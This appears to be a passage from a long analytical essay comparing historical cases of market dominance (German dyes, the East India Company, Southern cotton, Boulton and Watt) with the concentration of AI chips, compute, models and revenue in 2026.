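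Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that the important technologies for a country's rise are general-purpose ones, such as electricity, which are useful in almost every industry. *Tomorrow's Electricity* (Wellisz, 2024) summarizes the book as claiming that long-run growth comes from broad adoption across many sectors rather than dominance in a few. In the usual theory, by contrast, a country rises by inventing first and then dominating the fastest-growing new industries, such as cotton in the eighteenth century or chemicals in the late nineteenth, and the high profits from these leading sectors pay for its power.

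Adoption takes decades because firms must redesign their products and factories, and they need many people who understand the technology well enough to do so. Ding therefore emphasizes ordinary engineers more than famous inventors. In his account, Britain led the first Industrial Revolution because it had many mechanics who could apply iron machinery in different trades. Cotton, iron and steam together still made up less than a quarter of British manufacturing in the 1840s, so Britain's hold on them can hardly explain its whole economy. The United States later moved ahead because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories and trained large numbers of mechanical engineers. Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics in the 1980s but failed to overtake the United States, because American businesses made more use of computers.

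If Frey is right that Japanese firms were worse at exploring new technology than at refining it, then both competition among American inventors and adoption by American users mattered.

### German dyes

Synthetic dyes are a good test of Ding's theory, because few countries have dominated an industry as thoroughly as Germany dominated this one. In 1856 William Perkin, an English student, accidentally made a purple dye from a chemical in coal tar while trying to make quinine. He opened a factory near London the next year. Britain had the inventor, a patent, plenty of coal tar and the largest textile industry in the world. Yet Britain's lead was brief, according to *Germany beat the British to dominate dyes* (Zwirn, 2008).

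German firms at first copied British and French dyes, which was easy because Germany had no national patent law until 1877. They also hired from universities that trained far more chemists than Britain's did. Several of the best German chemists working in England went home in the 1860s, including August Hofmann, who had taught Perkin. By 1869 a German team had found a way to make alizarin, an important red dye, and applied for a British patent one day before Perkin did. In 1897 BASF began selling synthetic indigo. World output of natural indigo, most of it from India, fell from about 19,000 tons a year to about 1,000 by 1914.

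Germany produced about half of the world's synthetic dyes in the 1870s and at least 85% in 1913. Its majority lasted about forty years, until the First World War cut its factories off from most of their customers. The United States and Britain seized German patents and built their own dye industries, protected by tariffs, and by the mid-1920s Germany's share had fallen to roughly half.

Before 1914, Germany dominated dye-making, a leading industry, but did not overtake the United States as an economic power. America bought nearly all its dyes from Germany, yet it made more than twice as many manufactured goods as Germany and produced more per head. Dyes were less than 1% of German output. This supports Ding, though America also had about 50% more people than Germany, huge reserves of coal and oil, and a continent without internal tariffs. With so few cases of one great power overtaking another,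 it is hard to say how much of America's lead was due to the spread of machine tools.

The dye industry was also worth more to Germany than its sales. The same companies and chemists went on to make medicines, explosives and, at BASF, the synthetic ammonia that kept Germany supplied with munitions after it lost access to Chilean nitrate. A leading industry may add little to a country's total output but still determine whether the country can fight a war.

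| | Peak share | Years above half | What held the share up | What brought it down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, coal | About two-thirds around 1850 | At least 70 | An early start and demand from steam engines | American and German mines |
| Britain, all manufactured goods | 23% to 32%, 1870–1880 | None | Machines and the people who understood them | Industrialization in America and Germany |
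| United States, all manufactured goods | Perhaps 55% in 1945 | A few at most | Large factories that the war hadn't damaged | Recovery abroad, with American help |
| United States, nuclear warheads | 100% from 1945 to 1949 | Over 30 | A head start and secrecy | Soviet production |
| Combined Development Trust, uranium output | 97% in 1945 | At least 5 | Contracts for the richest ore | Low-grade mines and new discoveries |
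| Germany, synthetic dyes | At least 85% in 1913 | About 40 | Trained chemists and company laboratories | War, seized patents and tariffs |

Ding's theory implies that a country could have the best AI models for years and gain little from them if its hospitals, farms and factories were slow to use them. A rival with slightly worse models and more engineers might grow faster. The leader Davidson describes would have to spread AI quickly through its own economy while keeping it out of everyone else's, which is roughly what Parliament attempted with spinning machines.

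But Ding's mechanism is slow because people have to learn to use each new technology. AI that could redesign a factory and install its own software would remove much of that delay, at home and possibly abroad. The number of trained engineers would then matter less, and the leading country's share would depend more on whether foreigners could use its AI. The theory would look wrong if countries with the most capable models pulled ahead even though few of their firms had staff trained to use them. It would look stronger if growth rose first in countries where AI was already in ordinary use, whoever had developed it.

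## Whether control of one input becomes control of total output

Germany made most of the world's synthetic dyes before 1914, but the dyes added little to its total output. No firm or state has gone from supplying most of one good to producing most of everything. Most goods are too small a part of the economy for that. But some goods, such as cotton, were essential to much larger industries, and it is less obvious why the sellers couldn't demand most of what those industries earned.

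### The largest firms and states

Hadshar writes in *Extreme power concentration*, an article for the careers organization 80,000 Hours, that no country today earns more than about a quarter of world GDP and no company earns as much as 1%. Hadshar's example is Walmart, whose revenue equals about 0.6% of world GDP. Walmart's value added is less than 0.2% of world GDP, because most of its revenue goes to suppliers.

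An oil company is a better candidate for the largest firm, since it buys little from others. Saudi Aramco, the Saudi state oil company, made about $300 billion before tax in 2022, when oil was expensive. These are rough figures for some of the largest producers on record, with Angus Maddison's estimates for the countries:

| Producer | Date | Share of world output |
|---|---|---|
| China | 1820 | 33% |
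| United States | 1950 | 27% |
| Soviet Union | 1950 | Just under 10% |
| Britain | 1870 | 9% |
| General Motors | Mid-1950s | About 1% by sales, and less by value added |
| Saudi Aramco | 2022 | At least 0.3% |
| Walmart | Year to January 2026 | Less than 0.2% |

China produced 33% of world output because it had more than a third of the world's people, most of them farmers, not because it controlled any particular good. The Soviet Union came closest to being a single firm on this scale, because its government owned nearly all industry and planned production from Moscow.

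The Economist's *Could AI's leading men become as powerful as Ford or Rockefeller?* (2026) ranks five leading figures from each of 11 waves of American technology by their companies' revenue, workforce and market value, their control over those companies, and their own wealth. Henry Ford comes first. His family owned all of his company, which employed about 0.15% of the American population in 1925. Jeff Bezos is fourth, and Elon Musk is eighth, mostly because of his car and rocket businesses. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind are all in the bottom half.

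John D. Rockefeller's fortune reached about 1.5% of American GDP by the same estimate. That figure compares wealth accumulated over many years with a single year's output. If his assets earned 5% a year, his income was less than 0.1% of GDP. The ranking may also underrate the AI leaders, because it counts a company's employees but not its AI, even if that AI did the work of a million people.

### The East India Company and half of world trade

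According to many accounts, the English East India Company had a far larger share than any of these firms. A 2022 version of Wikipedia's article *East India Company* put the company's share at half of world trade during the mid-1700s and early 1800s.

The British East India Company can't have accounted for half of the world's trade. It had a legal monopoly on British trade with Asia, so it handled nearly all the Asian goods that entered England. The historian Ralph Davis estimated that these were about 13% of England's imports in the early 1750s and 15% in the early 1770s. If that 15% had been half of the world's trade, England's imports alone would have been more than three times the world's total trade. The company's exports to Asia were smaller than its imports. It also traded within Asia, but around 1740 the Dutch East India Company still did more business there.

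The claim may have started as one about particular goods, such as tea. Even if the claim were true, it wouldn't imply a share anywhere near half of world output, because exports were only a few per cent of that output around 1820.

The company's taxes are a better reason to rank it among the largest firms in history. India produced about 16% of world GDP in 1820. If the company had ruled all of India and taken a tenth of its output in tax, it would have received 1.6% of world output. It ruled only part of the country, and it gained its tax income by conquest rather than by selling anything.

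### The cotton embargo

The American South had a much stronger hold on a good that another country needed. In 1860 it supplied about 80% of Britain's raw cotton, most of which enslaved people had grown. Cotton textiles were Britain's largest export. James Henry Hammond, a senator from South Carolina, told the Senate in 1858 that England would collapse if the South sent no cotton for three years. Because "Cotton is king", he said, no country would dare to fight the South.

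When the Civil War began in April 1861, many Southerners expected a cotton shortage to force Britain to recognize the Confederacy and break the Union's naval blockade. Planters, merchants and local committees kept cotton away from the ports, though the Confederate government never passed an embargo law. Planters also switched land to food, and the crop fell from about 4.5 million bales in 1861 to 1.6 million in 1862.

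The embargo had little effect at first. Merchants had shipped most of the record 1860 crop before the war, and British mills had made more cloth than they could sell. Warehouses were full of raw cotton, yarn and finished goods, and anyone who owned these stocks gained as prices rose. The real shortage came in 1862, as British import figures show:

| Imports of raw cotton (million pounds) | 1860 | 1861 | 1862 | 1863 | 1864 |
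|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,116 | 820 | 14 | 6 | 14 |
| India | 204 | 369 | 393 | 434 | 506 |
| Egypt | 44 | 41 | 59 | 94 | 126 |
| All countries | 1,391 | 1,257 | 524 | 670 | 894 |

The price of cotton roughly quadrupled between 1860 and 1864. India's shipments to Britain rose about two and a half times and Egypt's nearly threefold, but together they replaced only about a third of the lost American cotton. Indian cotton also had shorter fibres and more dirt, so mills had to adjust their machines. By the end of 1862, about half a million people in the cotton districts depended on relief.

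Even so, Britain never recognized the Confederacy. The cabinet considered offering to mediate in the autumn of 1862 but decided against it. Historians disagree about the reasons, which included the danger of war with the United States, Britain's purchases of Northern grain, and public hostility to slavery. Losing the cotton did Britain great harm, but its ministers thought a war would do more. Some British businesses profited from the Civil War, including arms makers, shipbuilders, and producers of linen and wool.

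The Confederate states needed weapons, ships and machinery but had only about a tenth of American manufacturing. They could have bought more abroad by exporting as much cotton as possible in 1861, while the blockade was still weak. Cotton exports had earned $192 million in 1860, more than half of all American export income but only about 4% of American GDP. Southerners instead withheld the crop to influence Britain, which failed and lost them income they could have earned.

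The South lost the war but regained its majority of the British market during the 1870s. Its cotton was still better and cheaper than most of the alternatives.

### Boulton and Watt

James Watt's steam engine was a more promising basis for wealth than cotton, because steam power could be useful in almost every industry. Earlier engines, of the type Thomas Newcomen introduced in 1712, cooled their cylinder with cold water at every stroke and then had to reheat it. Watt condensed the steam in a separate chamber, so the cylinder stayed hot and the engine burned far less coal. He patented the idea in 1769. In 1775 Parliament extended the patent to 1800, and Watt went into partnership with Matthew Boulton, a Birmingham manufacturer.

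Boulton and Watt usually charged for a pumping engine by taking a third of what the customer saved on coal compared with a Newcomen engine. If a mine's old engine burned £900 of coal a year and Watt's burned £300, the mine would save £600, pay the partners £200 and keep £400. A colliery that could burn its own waste coal saved almost nothing, so many collieries kept their old engines. The best customers were the copper and tin mines of Cornwall, where coal had to come by sea.

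Cornish mine owners resented the payments. Several engineers built engines that copied the separate condenser, and Boulton and Watt spent much of the 1790s suing them. The partners won in 1799, a year before the patent expired.

Boulton and Watt's patent never gave them a majority even of steam engines. They built roughly 500 of the more than 2,000 that Britain acquired in the eighteenth century, and most of the others were of Newcomen's type. Waterwheels supplied more than three times as much power as steam in 1800. The economic historian Nick von Tunzelmann estimated that replacing every Watt engine with an older type that year would have cost Britain about 0.1% of its national income. A third of that, the share of fuel savings that Boulton and Watt usually charged, is less than 0.04%.

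After the patent expired in 1800, Watt and Boulton received no royalties, and the use of steam grew enormously. If Watt's invention had saved the same amount every year from 1775 to 1850, they would have received a third of the savings for 25 of the 75 years, or a ninth of the total. Their actual share was much smaller because most of the savings came after 1800. Such a small share is normal for inventors. The economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators in the United States captured about 2% of the value of their innovations between 1948 and 2001.

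The rest went first to the owners of mines and mills, and then to their customers as competition lowered prices. The economist Christian Catalini points out that the price of cotton yarn collapsed, and that by 1830 cotton goods made up about half of Britain's exports by value. Steam was only part of the reason, since spinning machines came first and many of them ran on water power.

| | Peak share | Years above half | What held the share up | What brought it down |
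|---|---|---|---|---|
| American South, Britain's cotton imports | About 80% in 1860 | About 40 before the war, and again from the 1870s | Fertile land and slave labour | War, the embargo and the Union blockade |
| Boulton and Watt, steam engines in Britain | About a fifth of those built in the eighteenth century | Probably none | A patent | Its expiry |

### What the owner of an input can charge

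A buyer will pay for an input only up to the cost of doing without it:

highest payment = buyer's earnings with the input − buyer's earnings with the best alternative

If a manufacturer earns $100 with a supplier's product and $70 with the next best alternative, the supplier can charge at most $30, however essential its product seems. A Cornish mine's best alternative to a Boulton and Watt engine was a Newcomen engine, so Boulton and Watt could charge for the coal their engine saved but not for the value of the copper.

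The supplier may not get all of the $30 either, because others often own inputs that are just as necessary. If the manufacturer, the supplier and a power company must all agree before anyone gains the extra $30, and they have equal bargaining power, each gets $10.

Railways illustrate how much the owners of other inputs can gain. Catalini cites estimates that American railways returned 3.5% a year to their owners in 1890 and 48% to society as a whole. Without the railways, farmland would have been worth 60% less. One railway tried to take over its customers' business. In the 1870s an affiliate of the Pennsylvania Railroad, the world's largest freight carrier, began refining oil. Standard Oil, which provided most of the railway's oil traffic, moved its freight to other lines. The Pennsylvania cut its rates ruinously to attract other shippers, then suffered a major strike in 1877. Standard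 Oil eventually bought the affiliate's assets.

Catalini expects AI developers to do no better than the railways. Like Azoulay and his co-authors, he thinks the profits will go to whoever owns what remains scarce, but he includes customer relationships and private data about how work is done, as well as chips. As developers move into law, finance and design, they compete with their own customers, who then have a reason to switch to open-weight models.

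In *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*, Kshirsagar doubts that AI will follow the pattern of the railways, whose owners couldn't take the farmers' gains. Regulators eventually limited railway rates, and the owners couldn't see which farms were most profitable and didn't know how to farm. No regulator limits what AI companies charge, and these companies can see which of their customers' products are succeeding. The large cloud companies that back them already sell competing software. AI chips are also useful for only one to three years, whereas railway tracks lasted for decades, so a bankrupt AI company would leave little behind for others to use cheaply.

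The first of these differences matters most for the historical argument. If farmers kept their gains partly because the government capped freight rates, complementary inputs alone didn't protect them. But the railways Catalini describes were already earning little in 1890, before regulation had much effect, and competition between lines seems to have been the main reason. AI companies face similar competition as long as several of them have models of about the same quality.

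### If AI supplied the other inputs

Boulton and Watt could not have taken over Cornish mining by building more engines, because a mine also needs miners, managers and ore. They bought shares in some mines but had far too little money to buy the industry. An AI developer might not need to buy existing companies, because AI could do the management and design work and operate mining robots. The developer could then enter an industry itself instead of selling to the companies already there.

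Labour is also a far larger input than cotton or steam ever was. Hadshar puts the world's spending on human labour at about $50 trillion a year, around half of GDP, and suggests that a similar fraction might eventually go to AI. Automating mental work alone could bring in tens of trillions. A company that supplied all the world's labour could therefore have revenue approaching half of world output just by charging what employers now pay people.

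An AI company would not necessarily be able to charge as much as the wages of the workers its AI replaced. If a rival's AI were nearly as good, buyers would compare the company's price with the rival's instead of with a human wage. People who had lost their jobs might also offer to work for less, which would make it cheaper to do without AI. And part of the company's revenue would go to its suppliers.

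Much also depends on whether the other inputs stay scarce. Economists use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input can replace another. If AI and machines both sell at competitive prices, the ratio of AI's income to machines' income changes in proportion to:

(quantity of AI / quantity of machines)^((σ − 1) / σ)

Suppose each starts with half of all income, and AI then becomes ten times as plentiful while the number of machines stays the same. If σ is 0.5, the two are hard to substitute. The ratio falls to a tenth, so AI's share of income drops to 9% and the owners of machines get the rest. If σ is 2, AI can often take the place of machines, and its share rises to 76%. (A monopolist could do better than 9% in the first case by restricting supply.)

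AI that could design and build machines would also change this, because machines wouldn't stay scarce. The developer could keep the new machines and earn both kinds of income. The limit on Boulton and Watt would then no longer apply to labour, design or equipment. But building enough machines takes time. In Davidson's example, the company's capital has to double about every month to overtake everyone else's before a rival catches up.

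Even then, others would still own some inputs. AI can't manufacture land or ore deposits, and their owners could charge more as everything else became cheap. Governments also decide who may mine, build and sell. Catalini notes that states are likely to be the most eager buyers of the most powerful AI, and that they can force a company to give them access or nationalize it. Hadshar worries that a company might become rich enough to influence or bypass governments, which would remove this limit too. Nobody knows whether governments would step in before a company became that powerful, and it probably depends on how quickly the company grew.

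### The dispute over "the only private company"

In August 2026 people argued publicly about the idea of one company taking over the economy. The investor Gavin Baker said on the *All-In* podcast that, according to several people he trusted, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had suggested that Anthropic could one day be "the only private company in the world".

This report is second-hand, and Anthropic disputes it. Baker gave no names, date or occasion. Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, called it "completely false", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Left as the Only Private Company in the World?*. Baker thanked Douglas for "setting the record straight", but added that several serious people in Silicon Valley had heard some version of the remark and believed it. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Anthropic's head of communications,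 Sasha de Marigny, called the claim "complete and utter nonsense".

Amodei replied to Baker at length on X on Saturday 15 August. Ma (2026), in *Dario Amodei admits AI suffers from a crisis of trust*, describes the post as unusual for someone who mostly avoids social media. David Sacks, a host of the podcast and formerly President Trump's adviser on AI, pointed out that Amodei had not directly addressed the alleged remark. Kahn reports that Amodei said a tendency towards concentration is very different from a future with only one or a few companies. Amodei doesn't draw this distinction in the post's passage on concentration, where he writes that AI is "*structurally* a technology that tends to concentrate power", because models improve as developers spend more on them. He thinks open-weight models would only shift some of that power to whoever has the most chips.

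There is good evidence that Amodei expects AI to concentrate power, but only hearsay that he expects Anthropic to be the last private company. AI could concentrate power in three or four large developers, each with a small fraction of world output.

Sacks accuses Anthropic of seeking strict regulation that only it could easily comply with. Catalini argues more mildly that regulation could protect the leading developers when the technology itself doesn't. Amodei replies that Anthropic tries to support rules that slow down the leaders and help smaller rivals. California's SB 53, for example, exempts companies below $500 million in revenue. That protects start-ups, but a competitor just above the threshold would have to comply with the same law as Anthropic with a small fraction of Anthropic's revenue.

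## How AI in late 2026 compares with the record

No company controls most of AI in late 2026, but some of the suppliers that AI developers depend on hold market shares as large as Standard Oil's. One Dutch company makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, one Taiwanese company makes most of those chips, and one American company designs most of the chips that run AI. The companies that own AI chips or train models on them, however, all have rivals of similar size.

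### Chips

Nvidia, the American chip designer, supplies about 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026). Koh's *Why is Nvidia king of the AI chip hill* (2026) cites industry figures of around 80%, and *英伟达，“护城河”遭围攻* (2026), from the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网, gives about 90%.

Much of the gap probably depends on whether the count includes chips that companies design for themselves. Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips* gives the computing power that each designer shipped in the last quarter of 2025, converted into equivalents of one Nvidia H100, the most common AI chip of 2023 and 2024. The last column leaves out Google and Amazon, which designed their chips mainly for their own data centres:

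| Designer | Shipments (thousand H100 equivalents) | Share | Share without Google and Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 2,960 | 65.5% | 89% |
| Google | 976 | 22% | |
| AMD | 226 | 5% | 7% |
| Amazon | 221 | 5% | |
| Huawei | 132 | 3% | 4% |

Nvidia's share is also higher when measured by spending instead of computing power. *AI Chip Sales*, a database from the research group Epoch AI, counts Nvidia's chips at the price customers pay and Google's at the price Google pays its suppliers. Suppose two chips do the same work, but Nvidia's costs the buyer $30,000 and Google's costs Google $15,000. If Nvidia ships three chips for every one of Google's, it has 75% of the computing power and 86% of the spending.

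Nvidia's profit margin is about 75%, so customers pay roughly four times what the chips cost to make. In the dominant-firm model, a seller with 60% of the market would choose that markup if raising its price by 1% lost it sales equal to only 0.8% of the market. Such a small loss is plausible in the short run, because Nvidia has reserved much of the most advanced factory capacity and rivals can't quickly make more chips. Customers also write their software with CUDA, Nvidia's programming toolkit, and would have to rework it to use another company's chips. IBM's mainframe customers also had to rework their software if they wanted to switch suppliers.

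Such a high margin attracts competitors. 虎嗅网 reports that about 150 companies are developing more than 200 AI chip designs, and that AMD's data-centre revenue more than doubled in a year, to $6.7 billion a quarter. Google has begun selling its TPU chips to other companies. Broadcom, which helps make TPUs, has also started shipping OpenAI's first chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Smaller rivals were winning customers even before Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned in the autumn, according to The Information's *AMD and Google Chip Away at Nvidia as Huang Exit Shakes Customers*.

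Evidence that Nvidia has lost much of its share is harder to find. *Nvidia reportedly tightens grip on AI inference market despite growing competition* (Chen, 2026) describes Nvidia as extending its dominance from training models to running them, where many rivals hoped to do better. Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*. But *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) finds that shipments from all designers have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, total shipments would have doubled between the end of 2025 and the third quarter of 2026, and Google's share would still have been about 22%.

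Nvidia and Google both depend on TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures their chips. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, Google designs a TPU and Broadcom orders it from TSMC. A customer that switches from Nvidia to Google therefore doesn't reduce TSMC's share. TSMC earns roughly 70% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue and, by most estimates, makes about 90% of the most advanced chips. It needs extreme ultraviolet lithography machines to print these chips, and only ASML sells them.

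### Who owns the chips

Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Another Epoch AI publication gives a share of about two-thirds, so the exact figure is uncertain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) lists Google as the largest owner, with about a quarter of the world total. Nearly four-fifths of Google's compute came from its own TPU chips.

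Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute, mostly from these companies. Some of these companies also compete with their customers. Google, for example, rents chips to Anthropic and develops its own models at Google DeepMind.

### Who uses the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much compute five frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, were using in December 2025. The last column assumes that chips equivalent to 16 million H100s were running worldwide:

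| Developer | Compute in use (H100 equivalents) | 90% confidence range | Share of 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1.25–2.19 million | 11% |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1.01–2.55 million | 10% |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 0.84–1.72 million | 7% |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 0.61–1.64 million | 6% |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 0.55–0.70 million | 4% |
| All five | 6,127,000 | | 38% |

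The world total is uncertain because new chips can take months to install. Companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents by then. About 16 million were running if installation took three months, but only about 12 million if it took six, which would put the five developers' share at 51%. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) concludes that the five probably had less than half. Other companies used the rest for work such as choosing which ads and videos to show people, running open-weight models, and research in biology and robotics.

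The leading developers' share may rise quickly. Epoch AI illustrates this with two developers who together start with 20% of the world's compute and quadruple it every year, while the world total triples:

| Year | Two leaders' compute | World total | Leaders' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 100 | 20% |
| 1 | 80 | 300 | 27% |
| 2 | 320 | 900 | 36% |
| 3 | 1,280 | 2,700 | 47% |
| 4 | 5,120 | 8,100 | 63% |
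| 5 | 20,480 | 24,300 | 84% |

The two companies' compute grows a third faster than the total each year, so their combined share doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% in the fifth year. If they were equally large, each would have 42% after five years. One company that started with OpenAI's 11% and grew at the same rate would need a little over five years to reach half the total.

The illustration also requires everyone else's growth to slow sharply. Other users' compute grows 2.75-fold in the first year but only 1.28-fold in the fifth, because the two leaders take most of the new chips. By the sixth year, the leaders would need more than the entire world supply, so their growth has to slow before then.

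Data from late 2026 suggest that Anthropic and OpenAI are still growing faster than the market. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic's spending on compute is rising fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Their computing power is probably rising faster still, because each dollar buys more of it every year. Anthropic has agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent one of xAI's data centres, which has the equivalent of about 300,000 H100s, and part of a second. One of the five developers in the table, xAI (now part of SpaceX), is therefore supplying another.

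Once the leaders use most of the world's compute, they can grow only as fast as the industry builds more. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. Epoch AI estimates that sustaining fourfold growth would then require this spending to more than double annually. If it doubled every year from $1 trillion in 2027, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, about an eighth of what the world produces now. That would be possible only if AI made the whole economy grow much faster. However, *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Hutcheson 2026) argues from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the immediate obstacle.

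### Models and prices

The lead in model quality changes quickly. Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first on 28 October 2026. Less than three weeks later, it ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Neon, ranked third the next day.

Open-weight models are further behind. According to Epoch AI, the best one at cybersecurity tasks in October 2026, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored about as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. The lag may differ for other skills, but half a year in cybersecurity is long enough to worry a bank, which matters for Noah Smith's argument that some buyers will pay almost anything for the best model.

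For other buyers, a model that was the best half a year ago may be good enough, and it will be much cheaper. Epoch AI estimates in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year, a rate that cuts it by more than three-quarters in seven months. The leading developers cut their own prices too. Artificial Analysis found that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of the earlier GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task.

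Open-weight competitors can also disappear if their developers stop releasing weights. Meta made its Llama models available to download through 2025, but in 2026 it released Muse Spark only through its own apps and a paid service. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) offers an economic model of such decisions. A developer sells to a company that builds an application, and that company learns how to get the best out of the developer's AI model. If this knowledge hardly matters, the developer does best to be fully open, charge a high fee and accept that the customer will leave when a rival appears. If it matters more, the developer withholds information that would help the customer switch. If it matters a great deal, the developer cuts its fee to win the customer early and can be more open, because the customer will stay anyway.

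The Chinese company Alibaba still releases the weights of many of its Qwen models, and other people have published more than 150,000 modified versions. This suggests that the competitive fringe would survive if one or two developers stopped contributing to it, though the count doesn't measure the models' market share.

### Revenue

Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing that *Fortune* reported in November. This exceeded its revenue for the first half of the year, which was $16.3 billion according to a draft of its prospectus cited by Parekh (2026) in *AI*. But quarterly growth slowed to about 47%, from about 144% in the second quarter.

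Anthropic's revenue is $68 billion at an annual rate, which is 0.05% to 0.06% of world GDP and less than a tenth of Walmart's revenue. Revenue also overstates Anthropic's contribution to GDP, since the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the same quarter. If all of that went to other firms, Anthropic's value added was at most about $7 billion for the quarter, an annual rate of roughly 0.02% of world GDP.

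A small share could become a large one if growth continued. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, it would equal half of today's world GDP in about four and a half years. If it only doubled each year, that would take almost ten years. These are not forecasts, and growth may already be slower. Anthropic's run rate, which is its recent revenue annualized, had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July. If so, revenue hardly grew during the rest of the quarter, unless the company calculates its run rate differently from the revenue in its accounts.

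Anthropic's rise also shows how quickly a leader can lose its place. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) puts the combined revenue run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI at $30 billion at the start of 2026 and $105 billion in August. Anthropic's share rose from 30% to 62% over that period. It overtook OpenAI despite starting the year with about two-thirds as much compute, so having more compute doesn't guarantee higher sales.

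### Whether a lead in AI research feeds on itself

Korinek and Vipra suggested that a leading developer might pull steadily ahead by using its best model to build the next one. There is now good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but less agreement about how much. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated in November 2026 that Anthropic's research had accelerated over the past year and that AI accounted for 80% of the acceleration. *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that AI accounted for less than half.

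Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so Tadepalli uses a formula that combines the two:

research progress ∝ labour^0.55 × compute^0.45

If AI doubles the work researchers can do but compute stays the same, progress rises by only 46%, because researchers produce ideas faster than the company can test them. The company therefore has a strong reason to double its research compute as well, which brings progress to double its original level. Tadepalli attributes this second increase to compute. One could reply that some of it should be attributed to AI, since the extra compute would have added less progress without AI.

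Whether a lead will last depends more on whether rivals can get the same advantage. Rivals with enough money can buy compute, but not a model that the leader keeps to itself. If Tadepalli is right, the best-funded companies should stay close together, but the company with the best internal model should pull ahead if AI does most of the work of developing new models.

Other measurements don't settle this. OpenAI's researchers have recently doubled the value of their coding-agent use roughly every month, according to Epoch AI, but this measures how much AI they use, not how much more they discover. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that developers publish how much of their research AI performs and how they divide their compute. If several did, outsiders could see whether the developer that relied most on AI was also improving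 fastest.

The rankings suggest that no developer is pulling away from its closest rivals. But all the leaders could be speeding up together and leaving the open-weight developers behind. Kokotajlo distinguishes between a lead in ideas and a lead in time. If frontier research has doubled in speed and open-weight models are still six or seven months behind, they now lack twice as many improvements as before.

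A developer could also strengthen its lead by refusing to sell its best model. The leading developers have stronger models than the ones they sell, and they restrict access to some new ones. Gemini 4 Carbon was open only to selected users when it took first place. Anthropic gives Claude Mythos 5.2 only to approved organizations in cybersecurity and biomedical research. But it sells the same underlying model to everyone as Claude Fable 5.2, with stronger safeguards against dangerous uses. These restrictions are much narrower than the hoarding Kokotajlo described.

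AI developers need revenue from customers to fund their research. Anthropic spends close to $40 billion a year on compute, and without sales it would have to raise nearly all of that from investors. This supports Christiano's reply to Kokotajlo that a project which kept its technology to itself would fall behind in compute.

### Attempts by governments to stop AI from spreading

The United States bans exports of Nvidia's most advanced chips, Blackwell and Rubin, to China. Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and their share had been falling. Google owned nearly five times as much. The Chinese figure excludes smuggled chips and compute that Chinese companies rent abroad. One study estimated that smugglers brought in more than 100,000 chips in 2024, but even if these were all H100s, they would raise China's total by only about a tenth.

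The export controls also helped Huawei. Epoch AI found that the company overtook Nvidia in 2025 as the largest source of AI computing power in China, after the United States restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The Chinese developer DeepSeek now plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia, according to Koh. Germany's chemical industry similarly gained a captive market when war cut off Chilean nitrate. But Germany already had a working ammonia plant, whereas China has to make its chips with older machines because it can't buy ASML's best ones.

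Limiting China's chips has not stopped its developers from making good models. China has a twentieth of the world's compute, but its developers have produced open-weight models that are about half a year behind the leading ones. Britain's ban on exporting spinning machines failed in a similar way, because workers who knew how to build them left the country.

China proposed export controls of its own on 16 October 2026, covering 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne reported that month that the draft would restrict Chinese companies from deploying certain models abroad but would let foreigners use them over the internet. It would also exempt technology that developers have already made public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. Rivals could therefore still study most of what Chinese developers release.

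Neither government is making the effort Davidson thinks a country would need to outgrow the rest of the world. American developers sell access to their models in most countries, and OpenAI alone has about a billion users worldwide. Anyone who pays can use these models to redesign a factory or train a competing system, though developers' terms usually forbid training competitors.

### Which signs fit which view

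| Stage of AI | Largest share | Years above half | What holds the share up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | ASML, 100% | About 7 in mass production | Specialized suppliers and decades of research |
| Making the most advanced chips | TSMC, about 90% | At least 5 | Practical knowledge and very expensive factories |
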